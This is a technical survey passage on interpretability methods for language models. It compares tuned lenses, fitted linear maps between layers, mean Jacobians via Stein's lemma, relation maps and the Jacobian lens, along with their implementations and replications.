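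A map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss. In Pythia 12B, the loss grew as the two layers' covariance matrices became less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity). The least-squares formula suggests a reason, since a fitted W contains the inverse of the source covariance and so suits only layers where the activations vary in a similar way. A map trained on output distributions probably depends on the covariance too. Maps also transferred badly from layers with a few very large coordinates to layers without them, and less badly in the opposite direction.

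Fine-tuning had surprisingly little effect on the maps. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna. At worst, its predictions were 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of the Vicuna-trained lens.

The tuned lens can predict tokens well even when Ah + b is a poor estimate of the last-layer activation, though, which is a drawback for carrying concept vectors between layers. The final normalisation removes the length of its input, so doubling both A and b leaves the decoded prediction unchanged. Errors in directions that barely affect the output also add almost nothing to the training loss. The method is still in use, and a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers it alongside the Jacobian lens.

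### Why neighbouring layers look almost linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted linear maps between consecutive layers of many language models, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They centred the activations at both layers and scaled each set so that its squared entries sum to 1. Their linearity score is 1 minus the smallest squared error a linear map can achieve, which equals the share of the target's variance that the best linear map explains. They reported scores of about 0.99.

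Most of that near-perfect score can come from the residual connection. The target is y = h + f(h), where f(h) is the layer's update. The error of any map W is then y − Wh = f(h) − (W − I)h, so predicting y leaves exactly the same error as predicting the update alone. Only the yardstick changes:

unexplained share of y = unexplained share of f × (variance of f / variance of y)

If the update typically has a tenth of the target's length (both measured from their averages), the ratio of their variances is 0.01. The layer then scores 0.99 even if a linear map can't predict any of the update, and 0.995 if the map explains half of the update's variance.

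Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each block adds a vector with a very small norm, and that the score falls considerably when they subtract the source activation first. The abstract mentions this drop, so the title overstates what the paper claims. They also found that the errors in some layers of OPT-1.3B are concentrated in a few tokens, which an average score does not show.

A map can also score well by predicting only a few high-variance coordinates. Salfati found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions contained 90% of the variance in the residual stream after block 3. When he kept only the eight most variable dimensions in blocks 3 to 8, which held about 95% of the variance, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 47 to 3,441. Yom Din and colleagues partly avoided this problem by scoring each coordinate separately and averaging the scores.

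Results are much more mixed when measurements exclude the residual connection. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), an early example, found that linear maps left 30% to 60% of the variance in BERT's feed-forward terms unexplained. The table compares this result with Whipp's and Salfati's.

| Work | Model | What the linear map predicts | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Dissect a Muppet* | BERT | Feed-forward terms | 0.40–0.70 |
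| Whipp | GPT-2 | Feed-forward output | 0.22–0.996 |
| Whipp | Pythia-160m | Feed-forward output | 0.45–0.99 |
| Whipp | llama-160m | Feed-forward output | 0.37–0.98 |
| Salfati | GPT-2 | Whole block's update | about 0.95 |
| Salfati | Mistral 7B | Whole block's update | 0.17–0.93 |

Whipp's scores come from held-out tokens and vary sharply from block to block. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and activation function, yet the second block scores 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia. Replacing the feed-forward step in that block with its linear fit raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. So we can't tell from a model's architecture which of its layers a linear map will fit well.

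Salfati's figures for GPT-2 look far more uniform, but they measure a different quantity and probably overstate how well the maps fit. He seems to have scored the maps on the same 8,192 tokens he fitted them to. He also divides the error by the total squared size of the update, without subtracting its average, so any constant part of the update that the map reproduces counts as explained. His Mistral scores rise steadily with depth, and this trend is harder to attribute to the method because he measured every block the same way.

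Linear maps that each fit one layer well may fit poorly when chained across many. When Salfati replaced five blocks in sequence with linear maps, the quality of fit dropped from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement slightly changes the activations that reach the next block, so the next map fits them less well. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) tries to correct for this by fine-tuning the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. For translating concepts, it is simpler to fit one map directly from source to target. The product of ten single-layer maps is one of the candidates in a direct regression, so the direct map can't have a larger squared error on the data used for fitting.

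Researchers who shorten models by deleting layers already fit such direct maps. *ReplaceMe* (2025) deletes several consecutive blocks and fits one matrix to compensate for them, but applies the matrix only to the feed-forward output of the block before the gap. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) fits an affine correction to the full activation at each deleted block. With the same 256 calibration samples, it kept higher average accuracy than ReplaceMe in every combination of model and pruning method tested. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much using the full activation helped.

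### Learning one family of maps for many relations

The shortage of examples affects relation maps most, because some relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset have only 19 subject–object pairs. Christ and colleagues address this by sharing parameters across all 47 relations. They train one small tensor network that takes a vector representing a relation and returns that relation's matrix.

In the simpler version, the matrix has the form

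W = P(r₁M₁ + r₂M₂ + … + rₖMₖ)Q

Q compresses the subject's activation from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100, and P expands the result back to 4,096. All relations share P, Q and the small matrices M₁ to Mₖ. Only the weights r₁ to rₖ differ between relations, and a further matrix computes them from the relation's vector. With 100 compressed dimensions and eight small matrices, one of the settings in the search, the family has about 930,000 parameters, compared with 788 million for forty-seven separate full-size matrices. At this setting, every W in the family has a rank of at most 100 and uses the same 100 input directions.

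Christ and colleagues train the network to predict the first token of the correct object, so their scores measure factual accuracy rather than agreement with the model. Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than both low-rank matrices trained separately for each relation and the Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%. However, the networks' scores appear to come from the pairs used in training, while each Jacobian map was estimated from only eight examples.

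Accuracy on held-out pairs is more modest, averaging 42% on an extended set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. The networks beat that baseline on 49 relations and matched it on eight. So although the maps can be stored compactly, the parameter count isn't evidence that they capture most of the information the model encodes.

The extended set also helped show what the maps encode. Christ and colleagues added relations that share a property, such as several whose answers are always countries, and again tested each map on the other relations' subjects. The country maps worked on one another's subjects, as did the antonym maps. The gender relations split into two groups, one for roles and occupations and one for people's names. The maps for age relations did not work on one another's subjects.

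Some of the overlap has little to do with meaning. One group contains relations such as "theorem named after mathematician", where the answer is in the subject's name and the map only has to copy it. The map for a word's first letter also works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Among the role relations, the maps scored about 65% on one another's subjects. These relations have only two possible answers, so a map that favoured the more common one could score fairly close to that. The evidence for a shared gender property is therefore weaker than the evidence for countries.

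If the maps extract broad properties, a network should be able to produce a usable map for a new relation only when it has learned a similar one, and Christ and colleagues found this pattern. On 20 relations left out of training, the network beat guessing the most common answer on 15, but it succeeded only where an existing map would have worked just as well. The exception was arithmetic, where a network trained on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 3" produced maps for unseen additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time. These maps failed when the relation vectors were replaced with random ones, so the network was using the regular order of the numbers in the relations' names. Relations such as "company CEO" and "fruit outside color" have no comparable order.

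## When do the Jacobian and the fitted map agree?

The mean Jacobian averages the network's slopes at individual inputs, while the least-squares map has the single slope that best fits all the inputs together. If the computation between the two layers were exactly affine, both methods would give the same matrix. In a real network the matrices can differ, however many examples one collects, because the function is curved or because the target depends on inputs other than the source activation.

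### Stein's lemma

As Yan, Ding and colleagues show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), curvature makes no difference if the source activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let h have the probability density p, let f be the function from source to target, and let E[…] stand for the average over inputs. The average derivative is

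E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h) p(h) dh

Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p. If f(h)p(h) goes to zero at both ends, the boundary term vanishes and

E[f′(h)] = −∫ f(h) p′(h) dh = −E[f(h) s(h)]

where s = p′/p is the derivative of log p, which statisticians call the score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², log p is a constant minus (h − μ)²/2σ², so the score is −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

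E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)] / σ²

The right-hand side is the covariance of f(h) and h, divided by the variance of h, which is the slope of the regression line. This result is Stein's lemma. For vectors, the score is −C⁻¹(h − μ), and the same steps give a mean Jacobian of KC⁻¹, the least-squares slope.

For other distributions, Yan and colleagues write the score as its Gaussian part plus a remainder r(h). The gap between the least-squares slope W and the mean Jacobian is then exactly

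W − E[J] = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

If h is normal, r is zero and the gap disappears for any f. The gap also disappears for any distribution if f is affine, so it requires both a non-affine f and a non-normal h. Since the affine part of f contributes nothing to the gap, we can replace f(h) − E[f(h)] in the formula with the error of the least-squares map. If that map fits almost perfectly, the gap is therefore small unless r is very large.

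### Some one-dimensional cases

The function f(h) = h³ has derivative 3h², which averages 3 when h is standard normal. The regression slope is E[h⁴]/E[h²], which is also 3. The two agree even though a straight line explains only 60% of the variance of h³.

If h is instead uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the average derivative is 1 and the regression slope is 0.6. For the cube and any distribution symmetric around zero, the average derivative is three times the variance. The regression slope is the kurtosis times the variance, where kurtosis is the average fourth power of h divided by the squared variance. The kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution, lower for lighter tails and higher for heavier ones. It is 1.8 for the uniform distribution and 4.2 for the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. With a variance of 1, the logistic distribution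 gives an average derivative of 3 and a regression slope of 4.2.

The formula does not apply to the uniform case, because Yan and colleagues assume a smooth density that is positive everywhere and the uniform density drops abruptly to zero at −1 and 1. The boundary term no longer vanishes, so the formula would give a gap of +0.6 instead of the true −0.4.

In one dimension the regression slope is also an average of derivatives, but its weights can differ from the input density. For a normal distribution the weights equal the density, which again shows why the two estimates agree. For the uniform distribution the weights are largest in the middle of the interval, where the cube is flat, so the regression slope is smaller than the average derivative. If there are only two possible inputs, equally likely, the weights are spread evenly over the interval between them, where there are no data.

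The gap can be large in this last case. Let f be tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and let h be −2 or 2 with equal probability. The derivative is 0.07 at both points, so the mean Jacobian is also 0.07. The regression line passes through both points and has a slope of 0.48, nearly seven times as steep.

The same happens in many dimensions when there are few examples. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that one affine function passes through all the examples if none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. The fit then measures slopes between examples, while the Jacobians measure slopes at each example. This result covers the eight-example regression that Hernandez and colleagues compared with their LRE, so the regression gave the correct slopes between its eight subjects.

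### Why mean Jacobians can be too small

Relations may have the same problem as the tanh example. At "Miles Davis", the network's output is saturated at "trumpet", so a small change in the subject's activation barely alters it. But the output has to change to "guitar" somewhere between the activations for Miles Davis and Cat Stevens, and Jacobians computed only at musicians would miss that steep part.

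Hernandez and colleagues measured how much the mean Jacobian W underestimates such changes. For pairs of subjects, they compared the actual change in the target activation along the straight line from one subject to the other with the change that W predicts. They report the ratio for four relations.

| Relation | Actual change / predicted change |
|---|---|
| Person's sport | 2.5 |
| Category of an object | 3.1 |
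| Country's capital | 4.2 |
| Birthplace associated with a name | 4.3 |

As defined, the ratio holds the rest of the prompt fixed, so it reflects curvature and not omitted inputs.

To compensate, they multiply the slope W by a constant β, so the map becomes βWs + b. They tried values of β from 0 to 5 on GPT-J and averaged the results over all relations. The table also gives the correlation between faithfulness and causality across relations.

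| β | Faithfulness | Correlation with causality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

With β = 0, the map returns the same vector for every subject, and this constant answer scores 0.17. Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 because faithfulness and causality agree best at that value. They did not choose it to match the measured ratios, all four of which are higher.

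They attribute the underestimation to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The subject's activation passes through layer normalisation before contributing to the target, so making the activation longer changes little downstream. They conclude that the Jacobian may give the right direction of change but the wrong size.

A simple case shows roughly how much normalisation alone could explain. Suppose the network only rescales each vector to length 1, and two subjects have activations of equal length at an angle θ to each other. With Jacobians computed at these two subjects, the ratio of actual to predicted change is 1/cos²(θ/2), which is 1.33 at 60 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees. A ratio of 2.5 would need an angle of more than 100 degrees, which seems unlikely for two athletes or two countries. A real network normalises many times, so the effect could build up, but other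 steps that level off, such as the softmax in attention, probably contribute too.

The target activation also goes through a final normalisation before the model decodes it into tokens. This comes after the target, so it can't affect the measured ratios, but it does affect faithfulness. Because it removes the length of βWs + b, faithfulness depends on the balance between the part that varies with the subject and the part that doesn't. Rohweder and colleagues explain the benefit of β in these terms. They write the prediction, with β included, as the mean of F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ), where the first term is the same for every new subject s. At β = 1 that term dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject, whereas a larger β gives more weight to what is particular to s. They try six values of β between 0.5 and 5 and adjust the bias term to match.

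The two explanations are compatible, because Rohweder and colleagues describe how too small a slope makes the predicted token wrong, and Hernandez and colleagues suggest why the slope is too small. If W had the right size, the subject-specific part would already have its proper weight at β = 1.

Still, β is a rough correction, and a good faithfulness score doesn't prove that βW is the true slope. Raising β from 2.25 to 5 lowers faithfulness by only seven points. The editing results are also hard to reconcile with βW being the slope. If βW is the slope, an edit computed by inverting it should be 2.25 times smaller than one computed from W. But Hernandez and colleagues found that edits worked better without that reduction, so they always computed causality with β = 1. One possible reason is that other token positions already contain information about the original subject from earlier layers,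 and the edit has to outweigh it.

Multiplying by a single number also scales every direction equally, although the network may level off in some directions and not in others. This would be a particular problem for maps between two layers at the same token, where the target is the source plus an update. The Jacobian then contains the identity matrix, which is already exactly right, and multiplying the whole matrix by 2.25 would make that part wrong.

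Fitting β to recorded activations would be a more direct way to choose it. The fitted β is the number that brings βW(s − s̄) closest to the recorded changes in the target, where s̄ is the average subject activation. In the tanh example this gives 6.8, the exact ratio of the two slopes. Because β is a single number, estimating it takes far fewer examples than estimating a matrix.

### When other inputs matter

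The target can also depend on something that the regression leaves out. Suppose y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The derivative of y with respect to h₁ is 1. A regression of y on h₁ alone has a slope of 1.8, because when h₁ is one unit higher, h₂ is on average 0.8 higher too. Stein's lemma doesn't remove this gap, since y is already linear in h₁ and h₂ and the gap remains even if they are normal. Including h₂ in the regression removes it, because the slopes on h₁ and h₂ are then both 1.

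Both numbers are correct, but the fitted slope suits a predictive reading of the map and the Jacobian suits a causal one. If we observe that h₁ is one unit higher than usual, we should expect y to be 1.8 higher, but if we raise h₁ by one unit ourselves and leave h₂ alone, y rises by 1. The two can even have opposite signs. For y = h₁ − 2h₂, the derivative with respect to h₁ is still 1, but the regression slope is −0.6.

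In a transformer, the omitted inputs include the activations at other token positions. Suppose a text mentions France before Paris, and the activations at both words encode French content. Some of the French content in later layers at "Paris" comes from the activation at "France", through attention. A map fitted from the source activation at "Paris" also predicts that content, because the two activations vary together across texts. But editing the activation at "Paris" does not change the one at "France", so the edit has less effect than the fitted map predicts.

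Yan and colleagues write the target as a function of the source activation alone, so their derivation leaves out the source-layer activations at other positions. The Jacobians they average hold those activations fixed. Under a normal distribution, the mean Jacobian is therefore guaranteed to equal the least-squares slope only if the other activations are unrelated to the source activation, which is rarely the case for words in the same text.

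Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe the logit lens and the tuned lens as mainly estimating which token the model is likely to predict next, and the Jacobian lens as characterising how the current activation influences the output.

The Jacobian describes small changes, so it can be the wrong slope for a large edit. In the tanh example, moving the input from −2 to 2 changes the output by 1.93. The fitted slope predicts this change exactly, while the mean Jacobian predicts 0.28. The ideal slope for a large edit is the average slope along the path of the edit, with all other inputs held fixed, and neither estimator gives that.

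### Measuring the gap in real models

Yan and colleagues measured the Jacobian lens's errors at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Their target was the average of the final-layer activations at the current and later positions. They call what the best affine map leaves unexplained the nonlinear error, and the gap between that map's slope and the Jacobian the non-Gaussian error. Both errors shrink as the source layer approaches the final layer, which Yan and colleagues use to explain why the lens fails in early layers.

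The trend fits their theory but is weak evidence for it. When the source layer is close to the target, the remaining computation is close to the identity, so both estimators approach the same matrix. Errors from omitted inputs would also shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output.

They also compute a total error by adding the squared nonlinear error to the sum of the squared entries of the slope gap. This can't be right in general, because the nonlinear error is in units of the target activation, while the slope gap is in units of target per unit of source. Expressing the source activations in units ten times smaller would shrink the second term by a factor of 100 and leave the first unchanged.

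The correct total is easy to derive. Let D = W − E[J] be the slope gap, and give the mean Jacobian the bias term that suits it best. Its error is then the least-squares error plus D(h − h̄). The least-squares error is uncorrelated with h, so the squares simply add:

total squared error = nonlinear error² + E‖D(h − h̄)‖²

The second term is trace(DCDᵀ), the slope gap D weighted by the covariance C of the source activations. The two formulas agree if C is the identity matrix.

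| Case | Nonlinear error² | True total | Total by Yan and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| tanh, inputs ±2 | 0 | 0.677 | 0.169 |

So the formula from Yan and colleagues can be too high or too low. They say that the measured total error supports their theory, but that comparison depends on how they scaled the activations. The weighting of directions matters a great deal in transformers, because some directions of the residual stream vary far more than others. A small difference in slope along a high-variance direction can add more error than a large difference along a low-variance one.

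Ostrow and colleagues object to the whole approach because hidden states are far from normally distributed. Some features are heavy-tailed, with many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and a few activations are far larger than the rest. The group prefers to explain the averaged Jacobian by how small disturbances grow through the layers. They are right that nothing guarantees the equality for real activations. However, the gap formula allows for other distributions, and a normal distribution is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. The size of the gap has to be measured.

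Heavy tails don't explain β either, at least in one dimension. Suppose h is zero 98% of the time and otherwise 10 or −10, equally often. The mean derivative of tanh is then 0.98, but the regression slope is only 0.1, because the rare large values dominate the fit. The mean Jacobian overestimates the slope here, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found an underestimate. Activations in separate clusters, like the inputs at −2 and 2, would make the mean Jacobian underestimate the slope.

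Guo and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements, though for single directions instead of whole matrices. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B into features, each with its own direction. For each feature associated with a task, such as naming a country's capital, they regressed the log-probability of the answer on the feature's strength at the last token and compared the slope with the average derivative in the feature's direction.

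The average derivative was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression slope, depending on the model. It also predicted the effect of an intervention much more accurately. For the features with the largest regression slopes, adding or subtracting a small amount of the feature's direction had a measured effect per unit that matched the average derivative almost exactly, with median ratios between 1.000 and 1.001. This effect was less than 1% of the regression slope.

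This test favours the derivative because the edits were small. But when edits to another set of features were as large as each feature's strongest recorded activation, the derivative was still closer than the regression slope in almost all cases. At five times that size, the linear approximation was inaccurate for most features.

Guo and colleagues also split the gap exactly into three terms. One comes from curvature, as in Stein's lemma, and one from omitted inputs. The third appears only when the size of the edit varies from prompt to prompt, as when a researcher deletes a feature. For edits of fixed size in these models, the median curvature term was 58% to 92% of the size of the regression slope, and the median omitted-input term was 41% to 59%.

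Guo and colleagues deleted features one at a time. When a deletion had an effect, derivatives computed for each prompt predicted its sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. Part of the difference arises because the regression uses only the last token. It therefore predicts no effect for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong sign.

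These gaps are much larger than the factors of 2.5 to 4.3 that Hernandez and colleagues measured, and Guo and colleagues' study design explains some of the difference. They regressed on one feature at a time, which omits the other positions and every other direction of the same activation. They also computed each slope within groups of at most eleven similar prompts. The recorded differences within a group span at most ten directions, and nearly all of a typical edit lay outside them. A full matrix fitted to many thousands of tokens would omit much less, so its gap from the mean Jacobian may be considerably smaller.

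## What does a Jacobian averaged over a whole corpus capture?

Hernandez and colleagues average Jacobians over eight subjects of one relation. The Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averages them over the positions in a large, mixed collection of texts, without selecting for a particular relation or concept. The resulting matrix describes how a change at the source layer affects the final layer on average across these texts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use it to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

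### Which derivatives go into the average

A change to the activation at position t can affect the final layer at the same position and, through attention, at every later one. It can't affect earlier positions. For each source layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues therefore define

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where the average runs over the prompts, the source positions t, and all target positions t′ from t onwards. They use 1,000 prompts that resemble a model's training data. To read an activation, they multiply it by J(ℓ), then apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. The lens has no bias term, and replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix turns it into the logit lens.

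A single Jacobian mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with effects specific to the current text. Averaging over many texts should leave mainly the general tendency, but the average still combines two effects. When t′ = t, the Jacobian contains the identity matrix, because the residual stream carries the activation straight to the final layer. When t′ is later than t, the whole effect has to pass through attention.

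### Sum or average over target positions

The formula in the paper averages over target positions, but Anthropic's reference code sums over them and averages only over source positions. A prompt with S positions has S(S + 1)/2 pairs of source and target positions. The formula divides the total by this number and the code divides it by S, so the code's matrix is (S + 1)/2 times larger, or 64.5 times for 128 tokens. For prompts of equal length, both versions produce the same list of tokens because the final normalisation removes this factor.

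The two versions are easy to tell apart when the source and target layers are the same, because only pairs with t′ = t then contribute. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which follows the code, reports exactly the identity matrix in that case. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the lens, averages over all pairs and gets 2/(S + 1) on the diagonal. Both are correct, but the difference in scale matters when comparing singular values between lenses.

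A third reading of the formula is to average over the targets separately for each source position, and then over the sources. This would change the relative weights of the position pairs as well as the scale. The last positions in a text have few positions after them, so pairs with t′ = t would get 4.2% of the weight in a 128-token prompt instead of 1.6%.

Later work also varies the target. Ostrow and colleagues exclude t′ = t from their definition, which removes the identity part. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, differentiate the final activation after normalisation, which gives less weight to positions where that activation has a large norm. The lens for Olmo 3 7B stops at the output of the second-to-last layer and skips the first four positions of each text, as do the lenses for eight models in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*.

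Mistakes in these details are hard to notice. Four wrong attempts at the Olmo lenses all gave plausible readouts. One had recorded each layer's input instead of its output, yet the resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, where 1 would mean identical up to scale. The implementation behind *jspace-lenses*, which offers a lens for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, produced a lens for Pythia-70m whose similarity to a published one ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across layers. The lowest of these is below the 0.96 that resulted from mixing up neighbouring layers in Olmo.

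### Exact and randomised estimates

As with the Jacobians for a relation, each backward pass gives one row of the matrix. To cover all pairs of positions at once, the starting gradient is set to 1 in coordinate i of the final activation at every target position. The gradient at position t is then row i summed over all targets from t onwards. The pass goes through every layer, so it gives row i for all source layers. For a model with 4,096 entries per activation, 1,000 prompts take about 4.1 million passes.

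Far fewer than 1,000 prompts may be enough. In the Anthropic paper's ablations, ten prompts gave a lens almost as good as 1,000 did, and the eight-model collection uses 25 prompts per model. With a small corpus, *JLence* computed all the matrices on an Apple M3 Max in about 90 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 minutes for a 9-billion-parameter one. The DeepSeek-Coder lens took about nine minutes for each of its 40 prompts on a laptop.

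Another collection, *jspace-lenses*, contains a lens for Qwen2.5-7B made with a randomised method, Hutchinson's estimator. In its standard form, one draws a vector z of random +1s and −1s and computes zᵀJ with one backward pass. The matrix z(zᵀJ) equals J on average, because zzᵀ averages to the identity. The collection uses 32 random vectors per prompt, whereas an exact Jacobian of this model needs 3,584 backward passes.

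Using random vectors saves less computation than it seems to. With 1,000 prompts and fresh random vectors for each, the noise adds an expected squared error of at least 11% of the mean Jacobian's squared size. The same 32,000 backward passes could compute exact Jacobians for about nine prompts, and averaging those would give a smaller expected squared error. Wu and colleagues use a different randomised method, which estimates only a low-rank version of the averaged Jacobian from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

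Reading a single activation h doesn't require computing the full matrix J. *JLence* approximates Jh by shifting the source activations across the corpus slightly in the direction of h, then slightly in the opposite direction, and comparing the final activations. The error is 0.5% to 2.1% with a suitable step size. On Gemma-2-9B, a step 100 times smaller raised the error from 0.5% to 33% because rounding errors were large relative to the difference between the final activations.

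### Intermediate concepts

A good lens should show concepts the model uses to reach an answer, even if they never appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Midway through "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in early layers, "nine" in later ones and then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the next token to copy.

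They found that the logit lens agrees closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers but is less reliable in earlier ones. The tuned lens tended to skip the intermediate concepts and show the final output. A map trained to match the model's output should do this, because an activation that represents "nine" usually leads to the output "seven".

Most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens seems to come from later target positions. In the paper's ablations, variants limited to a single target position did only slightly better than the logit lens. That makes sense because the name of an intermediate concept is rarely the next token but may well appear later.

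*JLence* tests smaller models on one prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. It records where each lens ranks "Paris" among all tokens, with 0 as the top rank.

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens in the middle layers | Logit lens starts to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 (layers 7–13) | 173–7,962 | About layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 (layers 8–10) | 50,000–120,000 | About layer 22 |
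| Gemma-2-2B | About 89 (layers 7–8) | 5,000–192,000 | About layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 (by layer 25) | 4,000–150,000 | Layer 31 |

These differences are large, but Paris is the answer, not the intermediate concept, so a lens that skipped ahead to the output would also rank it highly. The ranks of "France" are better evidence. "France" ranked first at layer 6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and between first and third from layer 25 to layer 40 in Gemma-2-9B. Even so, all of this evidence comes from a single question.

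The Jacobian lens may not improve on the logit lens in the smallest models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens was ahead by one rank, 220 to 221. Refitting on more data and changing the number of skipped positions did not reverse the result. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. By that measure, the logit lens was level or ahead in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the Jacobian lens was ahead in Qwen2.5-7B, for example by 10.7% to 2.7% at layer 19. The Jacobian lens's advantage may grow with model size, though matching the final output is a questionable test for a lens meant to show what comes before that output.

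### Early layers

Gurnee and colleagues find the readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. The nonlinear error that Yan and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B was also largest there. Part of the noise may come from using too few texts. *JLence* reports cleaner readouts in shallow layers after switching to a larger corpus, which reduces sampling noise but can't remove nonlinearity.

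*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a variant, the R-lens, that changes the derivatives. The network runs as usual, but the backward pass treats some factors as constants, including the one by which each normalisation step rescales its input. An ordinary derivative accounts for longer activations being scaled down more, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues blamed for slopes that are too small. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* claims that the R-lens gives cleaner readouts in early layers but provides no figures. The resulting matrix also no longer measures the true average effect of a small change, and measuring that effect was the main argument for using a Jacobian.

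### A small share of the activation

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the tokens' readout directions can together span the whole space, and almost any activation would be a mixture of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit each mixture to a few directions, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. They call the set of such mixtures the J-space. The best mixture accounted for at most about 10% of the variance in the activations, and for less in some layers.

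This percentage depends on how many directions the mixture may contain, and it should be compared with what chance would produce. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best 25 of 150,000 random directions would capture about 9% of a random vector's squared length. With twice as many dimensions, they would capture about 4.5%. So 10% means that most of an activation lies outside the J-space, but it isn't strong evidence that activations are built from token directions.

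The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors for Sonnet 4.5 by recording the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a mixture of 16 token directions and a remainder. The mixture accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. To test both parts, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item.

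| What they swapped | New item among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The tokens' own readout directions | 88% |
| The mixture of 16 token directions | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

They scaled all the edits to the same size, so the mixture was about four times longer than it is in the original concept vector.

Part of this gap follows from the definition of the directions. A token's readout direction is the average gradient of that token's score, so a small step along it raises the score more, on average, than an equally long step in any other direction. The remainder has almost no overlap with the 16 directions in the mixture, so adding a little of it should barely change those tokens' scores. The 88% is still informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that large edits will work in particular prompts.

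### Which directions survive the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues (October 2026) start from the fact that the mean of several matrices can be unlike any of them. Suppose that for half the texts the Jacobian stretches the first coordinate by 4 and the second by 1, and for the other half it does the reverse. Each Jacobian has one strong channel and a participation ratio of 1.12. Their mean stretches both coordinates by 2.5 and has a participation ratio of 2.

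They checked this in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. In each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using 96 texts from 16 datasets, and compared the 100 largest singular values of the mean Jacobian with those of the individual Jacobians. These differed visibly in all four models. They used only the next position as the target. An average that also included the current position would share the identity part with many of the Jacobians in it and might resemble them more.

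To find what the mean preserves, they take a direction v of length 1 at the source layer and split the length of Jv into three factors:

‖Jv‖ = context coherence × lag coherence × magnitude

- Magnitude is the average length of the change that v causes in the final activation, over all texts and later positions.
- Lag coherence is the share of that length left after averaging the changes over later positions within each text. It is 1 if the change always points the same way.
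- Context coherence is the share left after also averaging across texts.

The leading singular value of J is the largest value this product takes for any direction v:

σ₁ = max over v of (context coherence × lag coherence × magnitude)

For example, suppose that adding v changes one final coordinate by +3 at the next position and by −1 at the one after. The magnitude is 2 but the average change is 1, so the lag coherence is 0.5. If both signs are reversed in one text out of four, the average over texts falls to 0.5, so the context coherence is also 0.5. The weight of v is the product, 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A direction that always changes the coordinate by +1 has half the magnitude but twice the weight.

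The formula is true by definition, because the denominators cancel, but it helps explain which kinds of information the lens favours. The topic of a document affects many later words in a similar way, whereas information about the type of the current word soon stops mattering or changes its effect. Ostrow and colleagues use this to explain why the lens gave "orange" when the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about the painting. They also propose lenses that weight the later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency, which would pick up effects that alternate from word to word.

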